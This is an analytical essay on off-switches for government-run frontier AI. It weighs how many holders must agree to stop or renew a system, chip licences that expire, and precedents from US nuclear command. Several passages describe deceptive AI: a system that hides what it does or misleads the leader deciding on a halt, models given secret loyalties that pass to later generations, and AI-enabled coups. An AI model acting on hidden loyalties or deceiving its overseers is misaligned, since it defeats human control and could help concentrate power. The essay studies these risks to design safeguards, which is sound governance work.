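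In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) prove that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. In their example, the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror may draw the same wrong conclusion from it. If the monitoring data were misleading in one emergency out of twenty, holders who relied on those data could not be expected to decide correctly more than 95% of the time, however many holders there were. Discussion would not raise this limit, since the holders would be discussing the same data.

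In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single event that disables several parts at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one false report or one threat keeps all the holders from backing a needed stop. The missed-stop rate for one-of-three then rises from 0.1% to about 2.1% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001). Adding seven more holders would lower it only to 2.0%.

False stops can also have a common cause, so a rule that requires everyone's agreement gives much less protection against them if the holders all read the same report. Under three-of-three, if the holders make mistakes independently, about one false alarm in 8,000 leads to a stop. If a forged report convinced all three in 2% of false alarms, that rate would rise to about one in 50.

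The standard measure of shared failures is the beta factor, the share of a part's failures caused by events that affect the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is typically about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher for parts that share their surroundings, design or maintenance. If each holder still fails 10% of the time, a beta factor of 1% raises the missed-stop rate for one-of-three from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a beta factor of 10% raises it to 1.1%. At 50%, which the paper uses as a stressed scenario, the rate is 5%, still half that of a single holder.

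Officials probably have more in common than well-separated pumps do. They may read the same briefing, work in the same building and owe their jobs to the same minister. Even with machines, engineers usually know a lot about how often a single part fails but very little about how often several fail together, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). A government could run drills to see how often each holder answers the phone, but these would reveal little about how likely a single forgery is to fool all of them.

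Averages can also hide how badly a group will do in the hardest cases. Suppose that p is 0.99 in nine emergencies out of ten but only 0.09 in the tenth, when the evidence is misleading. The average is still 0.9, but the missed-stop rate for two-of-three rises from 2.8% to 9.8%, barely better than one holder acting alone. An AI system that concealed what it was doing could produce this kind of emergency.

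*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, separates the cause of a failure from the "coupling factor" that lets it spread. The distinction is useful for an off-switch because a government cannot prevent every forged report, but it can ensure that no single report is the only evidence every holder has. One holder might rely on the operators' logs, another on network traffic recorded by a separate agency, and a third on inspectors in the building. Each holder would then see less of the whole picture and may judge less well, but three holders with different evidence would probably still be better than ten who rely on the same dashboard.

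The device or clerk that counts the holders' votes can fail too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of AI agents whose answers go to a majority vote, points out that adding agents cannot bring the overall error rate below that of the vote-counting step. If a single server checks whether two of three officials have signed a stop order, whoever controls that server may be able to decide the outcome without persuading any of them.

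### Waiting for the last holder

The figures so far do not say how long a decision takes. Suppose that staff call all the holders at once, that each takes 30 minutes to reach on average, and that a holder who has not yet answered is equally likely to do so in any given minute. The average wait for the k-th holder is then:

30 minutes × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

With three holders, the first answers after 10 minutes on average, the second after 25 and the third after 55. Requiring any two of the three is therefore slightly faster than waiting for one particular person, which takes 30 minutes on average, but requiring all three is much slower.

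If the stop has to come within an hour, a late answer counts as a miss. Each holder has a 13.5% chance of not answering in time, which lowers p from 0.9 to about 0.78. The missed-stop rate rises to 22% for a single holder, 1.1% for one-of-three, 12.6% for two-of-three and 53% for three-of-three.

This assumes that members don't need to talk to each other. Sah and Stiglitz give a way to estimate how long discussion takes. If each member needs five minutes to explain what they know, three members on a conference call need 15 minutes and seven need 35. If they can speak only in pairs, for example over separate secure lines, three need 30 minutes and seven need three and a half hours. Sah and Stiglitz also note that asking people one after another, as a hierarchy does, tends to take longer than asking them all at once. A committee works as a hierarchy if an official will sign only after a superior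 has signed, whatever the written rule is.

### Permission that runs out

Under the rules described so far, a system keeps running until somebody acts to stop it. If permission to run is time-limited, the system instead stops unless the holders renew that permission. Nitzberg's keep-alive signal is an extreme version of this arrangement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licences that work as temporary passwords. Each unlocks a set amount of computing work, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such licences in a proposed "Compute Pause Button" for stopping very large training runs around the world.

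The most detailed design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), would put thousands of small security circuits in each future AI chip. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, who signs a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. The circuit checks the signature and adds to a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. While the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls.

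Petrie chose permissions that expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A government that runs its own data centre knows where its chips are, but expiring permissions would still work against a commander who cut the line to avoid receiving a stop order.

A rule for renewing permission is also a rule for stopping. If k of n holders must renew, n − k + 1 refusals stop the system, so raising k makes the system easier to stop. One refusal is enough when all three of three holders must renew, two when four of five must, and three when any one of three can. Sah and Stiglitz found the same equivalence in firms, where accepting every project that at least one unit approves is the same as rejecting only those that every unit vetoes.

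A holder whom nobody can reach counts against a stop under an ordinary stop rule, but towards one when permission to run needs renewing. Sah and Stiglitz observe that a unit with a veto has to tell the others which projects it has rejected. Similarly, a holder who forbids a system to run depends on the message getting through, while a holder who declines to renew permission does not have to send one.

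The number of holders who must agree also determines how many people an attacker would have to bribe or threaten. If all three holders must renew a system's permission to run, an enemy who wants an outage needs only one of them, while a faction that wants to keep a dangerous system running needs all three. If two of three must renew, either attacker needs two. In *How to Share a Secret*, which introduced one of the first methods for splitting a cryptographic key among several people, Shamir (1979) recommends choosing the number of holders and the number who must agree so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it. He warns that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

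The number of holders needed to restart a system determines whether a stop will last. If any one of three holders can stop a system and any two can restart it, two holders can reverse a stop made by the third. For a stop by k of n holders to survive the opposition of all the rest, a restart must need at least n − k + 1 holders, which in this case means all three. But then one stubborn or captured holder can keep the system off indefinitely.

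Permission to run can also expire by accident. Suppose that three holders must all renew it every day, and that each misses one day in a thousand because of illness, a lost key or a broken connection. The chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵, or about 67%. If only two of the three had to renew, the chance would be about 0.1%. The second figure holds only if the holders fail independently, and a severed cable could stop all three from renewing at once.

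Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, so that staff have time to restore communications or send licences by satellite or courier. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests that a chip could store several licences in advance to avoid needless interruptions. Losing the signing keys would be worse than losing the connection, because an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie would therefore keep encrypted backups in several places. To keep a thief from issuing licences, Petrie would also require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use the keys.

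Longer licences and stored ones also make a deliberate stop slower. If permission lasts a day and trouble begins an hour after a renewal, holders who refuse to renew must wait another 23 hours for the system to stop. If the chip stores a week's licences, they may have to wait a week. Permission that lasted only a minute would solve this, but a brief fault on the line would then halt the system. Expiry is probably best used as a backup to a faster stop order, in case the order never arrives or someone ignores it. Permission could then last for days, and accidental shutdowns would be rarer.

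### Bargaining, fear and learning

The formulas give each holder a fixed chance of failing, but real holders have their own interests and can attach conditions to their consent. A k-of-n rule with k below n weakens a single holder's bargaining position, because the others can seek consent from another holder instead. Holders can still bargain as a group.

Fear would lower p, because a holder who expects blame for a costly false stop, but none for waiting another hour, has a reason to wait. If fear lowered p from 0.9 to 0.6 for everyone, the missed-stop rate would be 6% for one-of-three, 35% for two-of-three and 78% for three-of-three. An outsider who wanted to keep the system running could therefore make missed stops much more likely with threats that only partly worked.

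The number of holders may affect how well each one judges. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) reviews research on committees whose members have their own interests, find that gathering information takes effort, and may share it selectively. A member of a large committee may not bother to study the evidence if someone else is likely to do it. *Optimum committee size* (Karotkin and Paroush, 2003) examines what happens when competence falls as a group grows. In the three-holder example, expanding to five and still deciding by majority would reduce missed stops only if each holder's p stayed above about 0.85.

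Holders may also adjust how much evidence they require to suit the rule. Someone who can halt a national system alone may want very strong evidence first, while someone who needs two colleagues to agree may vote for a stop on a hunch and leave the hard judgement to them. Sah and Stiglitz find something similar in firms. When a polyarchy and a hierarchy must accept the same share of projects, the units of the polyarchy apply the stricter standard. If holders behave this way, the real gap between one-of-three and three-of-three would be smaller than the table shows.

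Finally, if staff ask the holders in turn and the second simply follows the first, two signatures represent only one judgement. Holders will also remember how earlier alarms turned out. In the table's 10,000 alarms, the one-of-three rule produces about 100 justified stops and 1,412 needless ones, so about 14 of every 15 stops are needless. Under the two-of-three rule, more than half are justified. After a year or two under the one-of-three rule, many holders would hesitate to order a stop, and the rule's missed-stop rate would rise above 0.1%.

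## Authority in the hands of one leader

A government that did not want to wait for several holders to agree could give both stop authority and run authority to its leader alone. American nuclear command is the closest precedent and has worked in much this way since the 1940s. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

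### A power that began as a brake

The usual argument for giving this authority to one leader is speed, since a president might have only minutes to respond to a missile attack. Presidential control of nuclear weapons began with a decision to stop bombing. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, finds that President Truman had little to do with the orders for the first atomic attacks. Army leaders drafted the directive in July 1945, the secretary of war approved it, and the commander in the Pacific had some freedom to choose the day and the target. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later wrote that Truman had decided only "not to upset the existing plans".

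On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The Army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. A president first took personal control of nuclear weapons to halt an operation that his subordinates would otherwise have continued.

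Truman kept presidential control over nuclear weapons after the war. The early bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off, and he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one. In September 1948 the National Security Council made it formal policy that the president decides. The need for a fast response became the main justification only later, when planners began to fear a surprise Soviet attack.

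### From decision to order

Feaver distinguishes between times when the military wakes the president and times when the president wakes the military. If satellites detect missiles heading for the United States, officers at the warning and command centres open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people until they reach the president. Once the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the officers convene a formal "decision conference".

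A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a briefcase, known as the football, containing a short list of prepared strikes. The president can choose one, ask for a new plan if there is time, or wait. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card called the biscuit. The code proves that the caller is the president but unlocks nothing. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after their crews receive the message, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

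A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. Some analysts estimate that detection and transmission would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. No rule requires the president to launch in those minutes. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that American forces could survive a first strike, so a president may "ride out" the attack and decide afterwards.

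When the president calls the military first, the steps are much the same, but no incoming missile sets a deadline. The staff who take the call have time to ask why the president wants a strike and to bring in other officials.

### What advisers can and cannot do

Advisers can inform the president, argue and delay, but they have no veto. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask for more information rather than say "no". *A Sobering Duty*, Kos's study of each president's experience with nuclear command, found that presidents consulted their advisers but did not always take their advice.

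Officers must refuse an illegal order, and lawyers review the prepared strikes. CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) argues that presidents cannot use nuclear weapons however they personally wish. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Only a few senior officers would know enough to judge whether an order was legal. The underground launch crews would not know why it was given, and they are trained to presume it is lawful. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles and any two can launch it, so a launch could go ahead even if three crews refused.

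Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president who went mad on an ordinary day. He thought there was much less protection against a president who behaved erratically during a war, when a lawyer can more easily justify a strike.

An officer can disobey an order to launch or to restart a halted AI system, but a leader who leaves a dangerous system running has given no order to disobey. To correct that mistake, the officer would have to shut the system down without authority, which is a much bigger step than asking the president to explain.

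### How far the case for one leader carries over

Sole authority has three advantages: one person can decide faster than a group, an elected civilian rather than a general has the last word, and everyone in the chain of command knows whose order counts, so nobody has to choose between rival instructions in an emergency. Knight-Boyle is critical of sole authority but still concludes that it may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons for as long as they exist. A brief from the think tank CSIS records the worry that limits on the president would delay a response to an imminent attack and make allies and enemies less certain that the president would respond at all.

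For AI, the argument from speed supports sole authority to stop a system far better than sole authority to run one. A fault may require a halt within minutes. A halted system seems less likely to need restarting within ten minutes, unless it controls air defences or something equally urgent, and a government could write a separate rule for such systems. Civilian control is a good reason to keep the decision away from engineers, but it doesn't favour a single leader over legislators, who are also elected civilians. A clear chain of command is valuable both for stopping a system and for running one.

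A single decision-maker also depends heavily on good information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US general, warns that leaders may not know how far AI has shaped the intelligence they receive, and that people under stress tend to trust machines too much. A president deciding whether to halt a frontier system might be reading a briefing that the system helped write. If the system were misleading its users, it would need to persuade only one person.

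### Two improvised checks

Twice in the past half-century, senior officials have worried enough about a president to add safeguards of their own. In July 1974, as President Nixon faced impeachment, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that every White House order had to come to him at once, according to Taylor. Knight-Boyle, citing a 2014 obituary of Schlesinger, gives a more specific version, in which Schlesinger told officers to get approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear launch order.

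The reporting from the time is less clear about nuclear weapons. TIME cites a *New York Times* story of 25 August 1974 in which a senior Pentagon official said Schlesinger feared Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly. An instruction about every order would cover a nuclear one, but Schlesinger may have been worried about troops in Washington. History News Network reports that, apart from Schlesinger's own remarks, no evidence has emerged that Nixon or his staff considered military resistance. Nixon resigned on 9 August, so nobody tested the instruction.

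The second episode came at the end of President Trump's first term, when General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, twice called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack. Milley testified that the defense secretary had directed the call of 30 October 2020, and that China had asked for the one on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the Capitol. The calls were hardly secret, since ABC News' *Top general defends calls to China* (2021) reported that eight people joined him on the first and eleven on the second.

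Also on 8 January, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, phoned Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley then called in senior officers, including staff from the Pentagon's command centre. According to Knight-Boyle, he told officers in the nuclear chain to call him if the president gave an order. In a memorandum to Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) said that the meeting was to "refresh on these procedures". He said he was part of the "chain of communication" and had not tried to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command. The two accounts may be consistent. Defense Department guidelines already include the chairman in the discussion before a launch decision (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021, *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*), so Milley could have been reminding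 officers to follow the rules when he told them to call him.

Such checks have some value because a telephone call takes time, brings in a witness and gives a leader a chance to reconsider. But neither Schlesinger nor Milley could lawfully have blocked a valid order, and an officer who received one directly would have had no duty to obey them instead. The safeguard also existed only because of the particular people in those posts. A president chooses the defense secretary and can replace one who seems likely to interfere.

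If the informal check had worked, it would in effect have made Schlesinger a second holder whom nobody had elected or approved, under a rule that most of the government did not know about. Officers might have received contradictory instructions in the middle of a crisis. The staff of a state-run AI project may well agree among themselves to telephone one another before obeying a strange order, and they would probably be right to, but nobody designing an off-switch should count on such an agreement.

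### When the leader is missing

A sole leader can also be unable to use the off-switch because they have lost the codes, are incapacitated or cannot be reached. President Clinton reportedly mislaid his nuclear codes for months. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card still in them, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin. American law specifies who becomes president if the incumbent dies, and the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a living president unable to serve. But that takes a meeting, and it does not help if the president is only out of reach for an hour.

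During the early Cold War, American presidents delegated some of their authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use them against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Two years later an adviser warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative.

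Standing orders from the same period went further, calling for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he did. Later presidents narrowed the delegations until the last known one ended, apparently in 1992. Better warning and communications had made them less necessary, and, according to Kehler, the risks had come to outweigh the benefits.

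Delegation also has to survive a change of leader. One of President Ford's first acts in office, on the day Nixon resigned, was to sign a memorandum that put emergency instructions for using nuclear weapons into effect, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He did so under procedures dating from Eisenhower's presidency.

Britain uses a different arrangement, the letter of last resort. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and each submarine carries its letter in a safe. A commander opens it only if an attack has destroyed the British government and killed both the prime minister and the person named to decide in their place. The reported options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister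 leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

The letter lets an elected leader decide even after death, and it gives the commander no extra freedom while the leader is alive. But the leader has to write it without knowing what will have happened. A prime minister could write a similar letter to the manager of a state-run AI site, though there are usually better options. The leader could let several deputies order a stop whenever they cannot reach the leader. This is far less risky than letting them launch missiles, because staff can usually restart a stopped system. Another option is to let permission to run lapse unless the leader or a lawful successor renews it. A letter would be most useful for the few systems that a country could not safely switch off while it worked out who was in charge.

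### Stopping alone and running alone

Giving one leader sole authority to stop a frontier system is much less dangerous than giving one leader sole authority to run it. Stopping the system can cause an outage, which a restart can fix, but a leader who alone can run it can do irreversible harm, such as rigging an election or having opponents killed. Truman's order of August 1945 was a use of the authority to stop.

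One leader's authority to shut down a system is still open to abuse. Suppose a parliament's auditors, the courts and the electoral commission all came to rely on one state-run system to examine government records. A president who could cut off their access without anyone else's approval might do so a week before a vote, call it a security precaution and restore access afterwards. If the president's own office kept its access, the shutdown would also give one side exclusive use of the system.

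To guard against abuse, any stop that a leader orders alone could apply to every user, including the leader's staff, and lapse after a few days unless others confirm it. A leader who misused the switch would then disrupt their own office's work too. But the leader could no longer act alone to block a single compromised agency, and would have to ask the system's operators or another holder of the switch to do it.

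A leader can also refuse a needed stop. In the earlier illustration, a single holder with no motive to refuse missed one needed stop in ten, and a leader whose power depends on the system has a strong motive. The danger arises when *only* the leader may order a stop. If the leader and others may each order one alone, the decision can be as fast as with a single decision-maker, and one person's refusal doesn't prevent a stop. American nuclear authority is exclusive, which makes sense for launching weapons because every additional person who could launch them would add to the danger. That exclusivity is the feature of nuclear authority least suited to an off-switch.

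### When nobody is left to refuse

Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and these people might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this limit on power. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which many researchers and industry leaders in April 2025 thought plausible within five or ten years. It identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup using such systems, and describes three conditions that would help them.

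Singular loyalty means that the AI systems that replace staff openly obey one person. This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. The head of state could reasonably defend this design on the grounds that he or she is the lawful commander-in-chief. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

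Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a follow-up from 2026, cites South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, when several commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse. Refusal has been a weak check on nuclear launches, where a crew knows almost nothing and a few dissenters can't change the outcome. But a coup needs many people over hours or days, and they can see what they are taking part in. Replacing them with obedient machines would therefore remove a check that has worked.

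Secret loyalty is harder to detect because the system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A project's chief could tell obedient AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it to the next, and so on until a military bought one of the models. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, although Forethought judged in 2025 that the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection may improve too, but auditors could still miss a hidden loyalty if their tools were weaker than the project's or they could not see the training data.

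Exclusive access gives a few people capabilities that nobody else has. Forethought expects rising costs, faster progress and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading projects. Inside each project, security rules and automation could then leave only a handful of executives or officials with full access. They could use it to hack military systems or build weapons in secret. They could also stay within the political system and use better propaganda, selective prosecutions and a thorough search for constitutional loopholes.

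These conditions reinforce one another. In a scenario that combines them, the US government merges all frontier development into one project and appoints a director, who replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him. He has it build secret loyalties into every later system, including the military's, and when he disagrees with the president over a war, combat robots surround the White House. Even if the president had held sole legal authority over the off-switch throughout, it would have been of little use without independent staff to carry out the order.

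### Keeping a government project out of one person's hands

Forethought mainly advises governments to avoid a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. With only one project, nobody outside it would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and the whole government would depend on one supplier. If a state centralises anyway, Forethought prefers a public-private partnership to nationalisation and wants several organisations to sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees and courts should oversee the project, ideally with allied governments. Written rules should forbid using the project for personal or party advantage, and no single official should have too much power to decide alone.

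For military AI, Forethought recommends using several independent suppliers and either splitting command among many officers or requiring several officers to approve large operations. Security at AI projects should hold even against their most senior executives. Staff could record a digital fingerprint of each model's weights just after training, store it in several safe places and later use it to check that nobody has altered the model. Autonomous weapons should also have a remote off-switch that is under human control and does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. The recommendation does not specify who should hold the switch. If the head of state alone held it, the switch would still protect the country if the weapons stopped following orders, but nobody else could use it if the head of state turned against the country.

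The 2026 follow-up suggests that the US Congress put limits into the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year, because only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons and an administration could rescind it at any time. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, software would report suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies, and whistleblowers in secret programmes could speak to Congress. The article also recommends drafting a charter for a government AI project now, because officials will probably design one in a crisis and use whatever template exists. The charter would include a board representing several interests, outside audits, oversight that works under secrecy rules, and clauses that make the project's powers expire.

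A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might be able to remove the safeguards first. Forethought acknowledges this risk but argues that some safeguards need another party's consent to change, that removing others would alert and annoy powerful people, and that many leaders would seize power only if it were easy. This argument is convincing for opportunists, but less so for a popular president who has a loyal legislature and can point to an emergency.

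Centralisation also has advantages that can be overlooked when the focus is on coups. A single project could slow the race between companies, spend more on safety and better protect its weights from foreign theft. Forethought wants to share dangerous capabilities with more people, but this creates more opportunities for leaks, so it would restrict the military ones to a few government bodies. The follow-up concedes that its rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

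The proposal that AI systems should follow the law and refuse unlawful orders is harder to apply in a constitutional crisis, when the parties disagree about what the law is. Forethought admits that it is unclear what a system should do then, and that militaries may not trust one to decide. Whoever wrote the system's rules would have settled part of the dispute in advance, probably without knowing it. Knight-Boyle objects to giving unelected officials a veto over the president's nuclear orders, and that objection applies even more strongly to engineers at a company.

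Human staff often leave no record of why they obeyed, a weakness the follow-up suggests AI could correct. AI systems write out much of their reasoning and can log every instruction, so an automated government could in principle be easier to audit than one made up of people. This works only if someone other than the leader can read the logs and the leader cannot have logging switched off.

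## Two-person rules and required consent

Requiring a second person is a common protection against one person's error or treachery. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, found that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea, about which outsiders know little, claims to require two people at certain points in the launch process. They distinguish authority, the legal right to order the use of a weapon, from ability, the physical means to use it. Two-person rules divide the ability, but in the United States the president alone holds the authority.

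### Nobody alone with a weapon

The U.S. Air Force's (2020) version, the two-person concept, aims to minimise and detect any chance for someone alone to do something incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon or one of its critical parts. Areas where this could happen are called "no-lone zones". Anyone who learns that a person has been alone in one with an opportunity to tamper must report a violation, even if the person touched nothing.

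Under the two-person rule, both people must have passed a reliability programme, understand the task and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certification may not pair up, and a guard at the entrance does not count as the partner of someone inside. During some maintenance work, two combination locks secure a door, and no member of the team may know both combinations. Different people store and install the tamper-evident seals.

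### A missile launch, step by step

After the president gives an order, the Pentagon's command centre sends it to the underground launch crews as a coded message. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require two certified officers on duty in each launch centre. One may sleep, but both have to be awake whenever the container with the authentication codes is unlocked. The launch then goes as follows:

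1. Both officers check the message against a sealed code from their safe. Each of them must authenticate the order before the crew sends any command.
2. The crew enables the missiles with an unlock code that came in the message. An officer quoted by Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, compares this to cocking a pistol.
3. The officers turn their keys together, which sends one launch "vote" to the missiles.
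4. A second vote comes from a crew in another launch centre or from a command aircraft.

The two keys are often said to be 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* gives that distance for Delta One, a launch centre that is now a historic site, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives the same figure. In the different arrangement Wiese describes, the crew has to turn a key and three other switches at the same moment, which one officer also cannot do alone.

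In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) estimated that crews need little more than a minute to complete their checklist and as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

One of the officers Wiese interviewed says that a single crew can't launch by itself, but the safety rules suggest that its vote would eventually take effect if nobody cancelled it. They set a "one-vote timer" to at least 30 minutes, so that other launch centres have time to notice a lone launch command and cancel it. A single vote is probably allowed to take effect so that an enemy can't disable a whole squadron by destroying all but one of its launch centres. *Finger on the Nuclear Button* (2019), by Lewis and Tertrais, cites Blair for the claim that two officers can in some circumstances launch up to 50 missiles.

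In the nuclear forces, the rules for cancelling a launch are the closest equivalent to rules for an off-switch. At least two launch centres must normally be able to monitor and block each missile. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must start blocking it immediately, without asking anyone. Several centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. Except at high states of readiness, if only one centre is still working, the Air Force normally erases its launch codes and leaves it only the blocking code, so its crew can prevent a launch but can't cause one.

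### Locks inside the weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. Higher headquarters holds the code, so even a crew that ignored every rule could not arm the warhead without it. In June 1962, President Kennedy decided in *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (The White House, 1962) to buy these devices for all American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands, including those meant for allied forces.

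According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, early electromechanical versions took a four-digit code, which allows 10,000 combinations. Later versions took six digits, then twelve, and locked after a limited number of wrong tries. A thief with ten tries at a six-digit code would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing it.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) states that such measures aim to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A thief with enough time and skill might get round a lock, but the delay would give guards time to look for the weapon. In about 1997, submarines became the last American nuclear force to get devices that prevented a launch without a coded order from outside. For most of the Cold War, then, the main safeguards at sea were the crew's discipline and the two-person rule.

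### What the second officer does not check

All these measures test whether an order is genuine and whether the crew is carrying it out correctly, but not whether the president should have given it. They also don't prove that the president gave it. Blair points out that the Pentagon's command centre and its alternates hold all the codes in a launch order. If the codes match, the crews assume that the order came from the president. The defense secretary doesn't confirm the order, contrary to what many people believe.

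Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had served in Vietnam, asked about this gap in 1973 while training as a missile officer. He wanted to know how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know this. It took him off the course and later discharged him.

Officials often reassure the public that the military would refuse a mad launch order. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, asks why they don't make this veto formal if they are relying on it. An informal veto leaves everyone guessing in the middle of a crisis. Wellerstein expects most people to agree that an officer in a silo should not judge whether to refuse an order, but says the country must then name somebody who should or admit that nobody does.

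Submarine crews are a partial exception. If an order came without an earlier rise in alert, Blair expected them to surface and confirm it, and Lewis and Tertrais mention a captain who said he would also insist on a justification. A land-based crew with a one-minute checklist has no chance to do either.

An AI project that borrowed only the launch crews' procedure would have the same gap. Two operators with separate keys could keep an intruder or a disloyal colleague from starting a frontier system. But if a minister lawfully ordered them to start it for a bad purpose, both would confirm that the order was authentic and turn their keys.

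### Adding consent at the top

Betts and Waxman (2017) propose in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* that two more officials be required to approve any order to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Either could delegate this task. The rule would not apply when the country was under attack, so it would not slow retaliation.

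Betts and Waxman argue that this would secure presidential control as well as limit it. Today, a president might start a war without proper advice, but officers might also refuse a lawful order because it seemed irrational. Officers would have a reason to obey an order that came with both certificates, and firm legal grounds to refuse one that lacked either. An aide who misused the president's codes, or a hacker who inserted a false order, would have more people to deceive.

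Only the attorney general's certificate would confirm more than the order's authenticity. It would confirm that the order was legal, but a legal order could still be a terrible one. Blair thought the proposal one of the strongest of its kind, but expected the legal review to become a formality unless lawyers worked out firm guidelines beforehand. Wellerstein is more doubtful, because American planners already regard war plans of many sizes as compatible with the laws of war.

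Other critics object to changing the system at all. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, credits the existing system with helping to deter the use of nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. That record is some evidence, but few presidents in that period came close to ordering a first strike, so it shows little about how the system would cope with one who did. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that potential adversaries see states with collective decisions as less credible, which counts against the worry that limits on a president would weaken deterrence. Still, they would not give anyone a veto, and would require only that the president, if time allows, hear from the vice-president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

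A bill sponsored by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would set a stricter rule, barring a president from using nuclear weapons unless an enemy had already launched a nuclear attack or Congress had declared war and expressly authorised their use. When its sponsors reintroduced it in 2019, it had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, according to *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, which opposes such limits. Representative Ron Dellums proposed a similar rule in 1972.

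None of these bills has become law. After holding a hearing on the subject in November 2017, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee told reporters that he did "not see a legislative solution today", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) found that Congress had still not acted more than a year after the attack on the Capitol.

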